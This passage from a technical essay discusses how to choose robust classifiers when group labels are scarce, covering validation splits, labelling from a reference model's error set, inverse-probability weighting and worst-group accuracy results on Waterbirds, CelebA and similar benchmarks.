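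The developer can get an unbiased score for the winner by choosing it on one half of the validation set and scoring it on the other. Each half of the invented set has about 300 mistakes. If ten candidates were equally good, the winner would average about 54% on the half used to choose it and 50% on the other. A drop of that size means the lead was mostly luck. The developer can then swap the halves and choose again. If the second choice is a different model, and each model scores about the same on the half not used to choose it, there is no clear winner.

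Splitting the validation set makes the choice noisier, since each half has only half the mistakes. Methods that retrain the last layer may also need part of the validation set. LaBonte and colleagues use one half for retraining and the other for selection, so an unbiased final score would require a third part.

Machine-learning competitions have a similar problem, because entrants who test repeatedly on the same data can end up fitting it. *Shaky Prepend* (Zhang, Hsu and Balakrishnan, 2026) adapts a remedy from competitions to an algorithm that improves its predictions one group at a time. The algorithm makes a change only if the group's gain, multiplied by its share of the data, exceeds a threshold. It adds random noise to both the gain and the threshold. In a simulation with groups of unequal size, a version with the size weighting but no noise had the lowest total loss and the lowest worst-group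 loss. A developer could apply a similar threshold by keeping a well-tuned ERM model unless another model scores higher by more than about two standard errors.

### Reading the errors and comparing the winners

A reader can estimate how many class labels in the error set are wrong by checking a random sample. In the earlier example, 95 of the 600 apparent mistakes were wrong labels, so a reader who checked 100 would find about 16, give or take 7. The reader should judge each example without seeing the recorded class or any model's prediction, since either could influence them. If a corrected label agrees with the reference's prediction, the example leaves the error set for every candidate. Standard benchmarks need this check too. LaBonte and colleagues note that Waterbirds contains wrong class labels, and *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever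 Hans* warns that the attribute labels in CelebA are inconsistent and sometimes wrong.

The training method in *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* suggests a way to check more mistakes than anyone could read. It raises the weight of high-loss training examples only if a simple function of the network's features can pick them out. Such a function can separate birds on the wrong background from the rest, but not a random scatter of mislabelled images. A developer could train a linear classifier to predict, from an example's features and class label, whether the reference model misclassifies it, and then test the classifier on held-out examples. If it predicts the mistakes well, they have something in common. If it does no better than chance, they may be mostly wrong labels or unrelated hard cases. This use of the idea is untested, and the result would need careful interpretation because mistakes near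 the boundary between classes are also partly predictable.

The developer can also compare which models win under several criteria, such as the harmonic score, worst-class accuracy and the minimum over cells of true and predicted class. If the same model wins under all of them, the choice doesn't depend on an arbitrary weight. Agreement still doesn't guarantee a good choice, since M would win under every criterion in the earlier comparison if the small group shared a class with the middle group. If different models win, that is a good reason to label some groups, because the labels could change the decision.

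### When very few examples decide

Group labels don't help much if the worst group has only a handful of examples. The reproducibility study tested this deliberately. For four of its five image datasets, it used 800 training images and 200 validation images, with only two validation images in each minority group. It then chose among corrected models by mean accuracy over the four groups, so getting one more minority image right raised a model's score by 12.5 points.

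If a group has two validation examples, a model with 40% accuracy on that group gets both right 16% of the time, so about eight of 50 such models would have a perfect score on it. A model with 80% accuracy gets at least one wrong 36% of the time.

The study found errors of this kind with P-ClArC, which removes a spurious attribute's direction from a network's internal representation at a layer the developer chooses. On one version of CelebA, the validation score was highest at layer 1 but test performance was highest at layer 6, so the study's selection rule picked a worse model. On a synthetic dataset of coloured squares, the same layer was best in both validation and testing. Validation scores were too high there as well, but they ranked the models fairly well, probably because examples within a group differ so little that two can represent the rest.

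For the comparison of tuning criteria described earlier, Zhang and colleagues built the data so that one solution had the lower total loss and another had the lower loss on the worst group. With little data, tuning for the worst group was least reliable for an algorithm that itself makes random choices. They advise tuning for total loss when validation data are scarce. This avoids the noisy worst-group score, but it is risky if the validation set contains the same spurious correlation as the training set, because average accuracy is then biased towards models that use the shortcut.

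A compromise is to average over several weak groups. In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) built image datasets by repainting photographs in different styles. With $K$ classes and $K$ styles, there are $K^2$ groups. In training, each class appears mostly in one style. They tuned a method that reduces every group to the size of the smallest, using three validation criteria: average accuracy, worst-group accuracy, and the mean accuracy of the three worst groups.

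On a dataset of textures, with 50 runs per configuration, selecting models by their mean accuracy on the three worst groups gave the highest test WGA when there were 16 or more groups. With 64 groups, even selecting by average accuracy worked slightly better than selecting by WGA. The validation set was balanced across groups, so average accuracy didn't favor models that relied on the shortcut as it would on an ordinary validation set.

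Mussard and colleagues explain that, with many groups, one is likely to have low accuracy by chance or because its images are poor. Worst-group accuracy is then near zero for many settings, so it barely helps the search choose between them. A developer who divides the error set into many cells could average the three lowest cell accuracies for the same reason. With only four cells, that average would be close to the mean of all four.

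### How many examples to label

A developer who labels examples at random must label $50/p$ of them to expect 50 from a group that makes up a share $p$ of the data. For a group that makes up 1%, that is 5,000. To have a 95% chance of finding at least 50, the developer would need to label about 6,200. With 50 examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 5.7 points, which is enough to distinguish N's 80% from M's 40% on the small group, but not 80% from 85%.

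Drawing from the error set takes far fewer labels. The small group makes up 60 of the 600 mistakes in the invented set, so a developer can expect to find 50 of its members by labelling 500 mistakes. The reduction on real data depends on how over-represented the group is in the error set. Liu and colleagues measured this on the training mistakes of JTT's first model. The last two columns show the number of labels needed to expect 50 members of the worst group.

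| Dataset | Group's share of data | Group's share of mistakes | Random labels | Labels from the error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.2% | 19.1% | 4,200 | 260 |
| CelebA | 0.9% | 9.4% | 5,600 | 530 |
| CivilComments | 0.9% | 7.8% | 5,600 | 640 |
| MultiNLI | 1.0% | 2.2% | 5,000 | 2,300 |

Liu and colleagues tuned that first model with group labels, and mistakes on validation data may contain a different mix of groups, so the savings could be smaller. The validation set also has to contain enough members of the group. A validation set the size of the Waterbirds one, but with the training set's group proportions, would have only about 14 waterbirds on land.

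Labels from the error set give a biased estimate of group accuracy, because they cover only the members that the reference got wrong. N is right on 75% of the small group's mistakes but on 80% of the whole group, and for M the figures are 17% and 40%. To correct this, the developer also labels some examples outside the error set and weights each example by the inverse of its chance of selection, $\pi_i$:

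$$\hat A_g(f)=\frac{\sum_{i\in S_g}\mathbf{1}[f(x_i)=y_i]/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in S_g}1/\pi_i},$$

where $S_g$ contains the labelled examples that turn out to belong to group $g$.

Suppose the developer labels 500 of the 600 mistakes and 1,000 of the other 9,400 examples. Each labelled mistake then has a weight of 1.2, and each of the other labelled examples has a weight of 9.4. The developer can expect to find 50 members of the small group among the mistakes and about four elsewhere, and those four carry 40% of the group's weight. The standard error of N's estimated accuracy is about 7.5 points, compared with about 10 points with 1,500 examples labelled at random. For M it is about 11 points instead of 13. So the error set is very good for finding a group, but reweighting removes much of its advantage for estimating the group's accuracy.

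Comparing two finalists takes fewer group labels, because only the examples on which they disagree can affect the difference in their accuracy. M and N could disagree on as few as 310 of the 10,000 examples. By labelling the groups of those 310, the developer would learn that M has 180 more right answers than N in the large group and 90 more in the middle group, while N has 40 more in the small group. These counts need no reweighting. Labelling a modest random sample then gives a rough idea of the group sizes, which is enough to see that 40 answers change the small group's accuracy far more than 180 change the large group's. Real models would disagree on more examples than this minimum, but usually still on a small part of the data.

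Liu and colleagues point out that labelling even a small validation set requires someone to know about the spurious correlation. Looking through misclassified examples may suggest which attribute to label, but labelling it automatically is risky. The reproducibility study tried SpRAy, which clusters images by the regions that influenced a model's prediction. On portraits with a spurious watermark, only 20% of the images it placed in one minority group belonged there. With these labels, the method RR-ClArC reached a mean group accuracy of 57.0% on the test set, compared with 68.7% with true labels. One of its 20 best-scoring candidates would have come close to 68.7%, so much of the loss came from using wrong group labels to choose among them.

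### Results with few group labels

A small number of correct group labels can be enough if the candidates differ a lot. Liu and colleagues tuned JTT by WGA on progressively smaller validation sets and measured WGA on the test set:

| Dataset | Full validation set | One fifth | One tenth | One twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.7% | 84.0% | 86.9% | 76.0% |
| CelebA | 81.1% | 81.1% | 81.1% | 82.2% |

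A tenth of the Waterbirds validation set is 119 images, about 13 of which show waterbirds on land. A twentieth has only about seven, so one image changes the group's accuracy by 14 points, and the final WGA falls by more than 10 points. A twentieth of CelebA's validation set is 993 images, with only about nine blond men, but the final WGA doesn't fall. On CelebA, JTT's WGA varies widely between settings. Tuning by average accuracy had given a WGA of only 40.6%, and nine examples are enough to rule out a model that bad.

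LaBonte and colleagues went further with SELF, which finetunes the last layer on selected examples. They tuned it with 1% of the group labels in their selection data, which left six images on Waterbirds and 99 on CelebA, and report that it remained robust. So few labels can hardly have been enough to measure WGA, since 99 CelebA images drawn at random have a 40% chance of including no blond men. More likely, SELF remained robust because most of the settings they tried worked reasonably well. They searched only three set sizes, three learning rates and three checkpoints or dropout rates. A method that works well at most settings reduces the need for group labels, while JTT's fall on Waterbirds suggests that methods more sensitive to their settings need more labels.

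A developer with few group labels can also combine them with a score for all the data, as in the weighted mean from *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*. That rule would choose N over M once more than 5.4% of the small group, or about six members, had group labels. But with six examples, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 16 points, so the choice would still depend heavily on luck. The paper also reports decent results on some datasets using a balanced validation set without group labels.

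### Choosing a model or retraining one

Group labels on held-out data can also improve a model directly. DFR uses them to retrain a network's last layer with the groups in equal proportions. LaBonte and colleagues compared DFR with retraining that balances only the classes, which needs no group labels. They kept all other settings fixed, so the difference between the two methods shows how much the labels help with retraining, not with model selection.

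| Dataset | WGA, classes balanced | WGA, groups balanced |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 92.6% | 92.4% |
| CelebA | 73.7% | 87.0% |
| CivilComments | 80.4% | 81.8% |
| MultiNLI | 64.7% | 70.8% |

On Waterbirds the labels added nothing, because the held-out images already had balanced backgrounds within each class. On CelebA they added 13 points but required nearly 10,000 labelled images, about 90 of which showed blond men.

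Retraining seems to need more group labels than selection does. When LaBonte and colleagues left very few group labels, SELF, which used them only for selection, kept more of its performance than DFR did. In the reproducibility study, DFR had eight images per group on most datasets, and on one version of CelebA its WGA fell from 38.2% to 35.8%. On a medical dataset with 93 images per group, its WGA rose from 48.1% to 70.8%. The images came from the network's own training set, most of which the network already classified correctly, so new images might have worked better.

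A developer with a few dozen labelled examples from the worst group will therefore probably gain more from using them to compare the final candidate models than from retraining on them. A developer with several hundred can reasonably retrain on some and measure accuracy on the rest, since accuracy on the examples used for retraining would again be too high.
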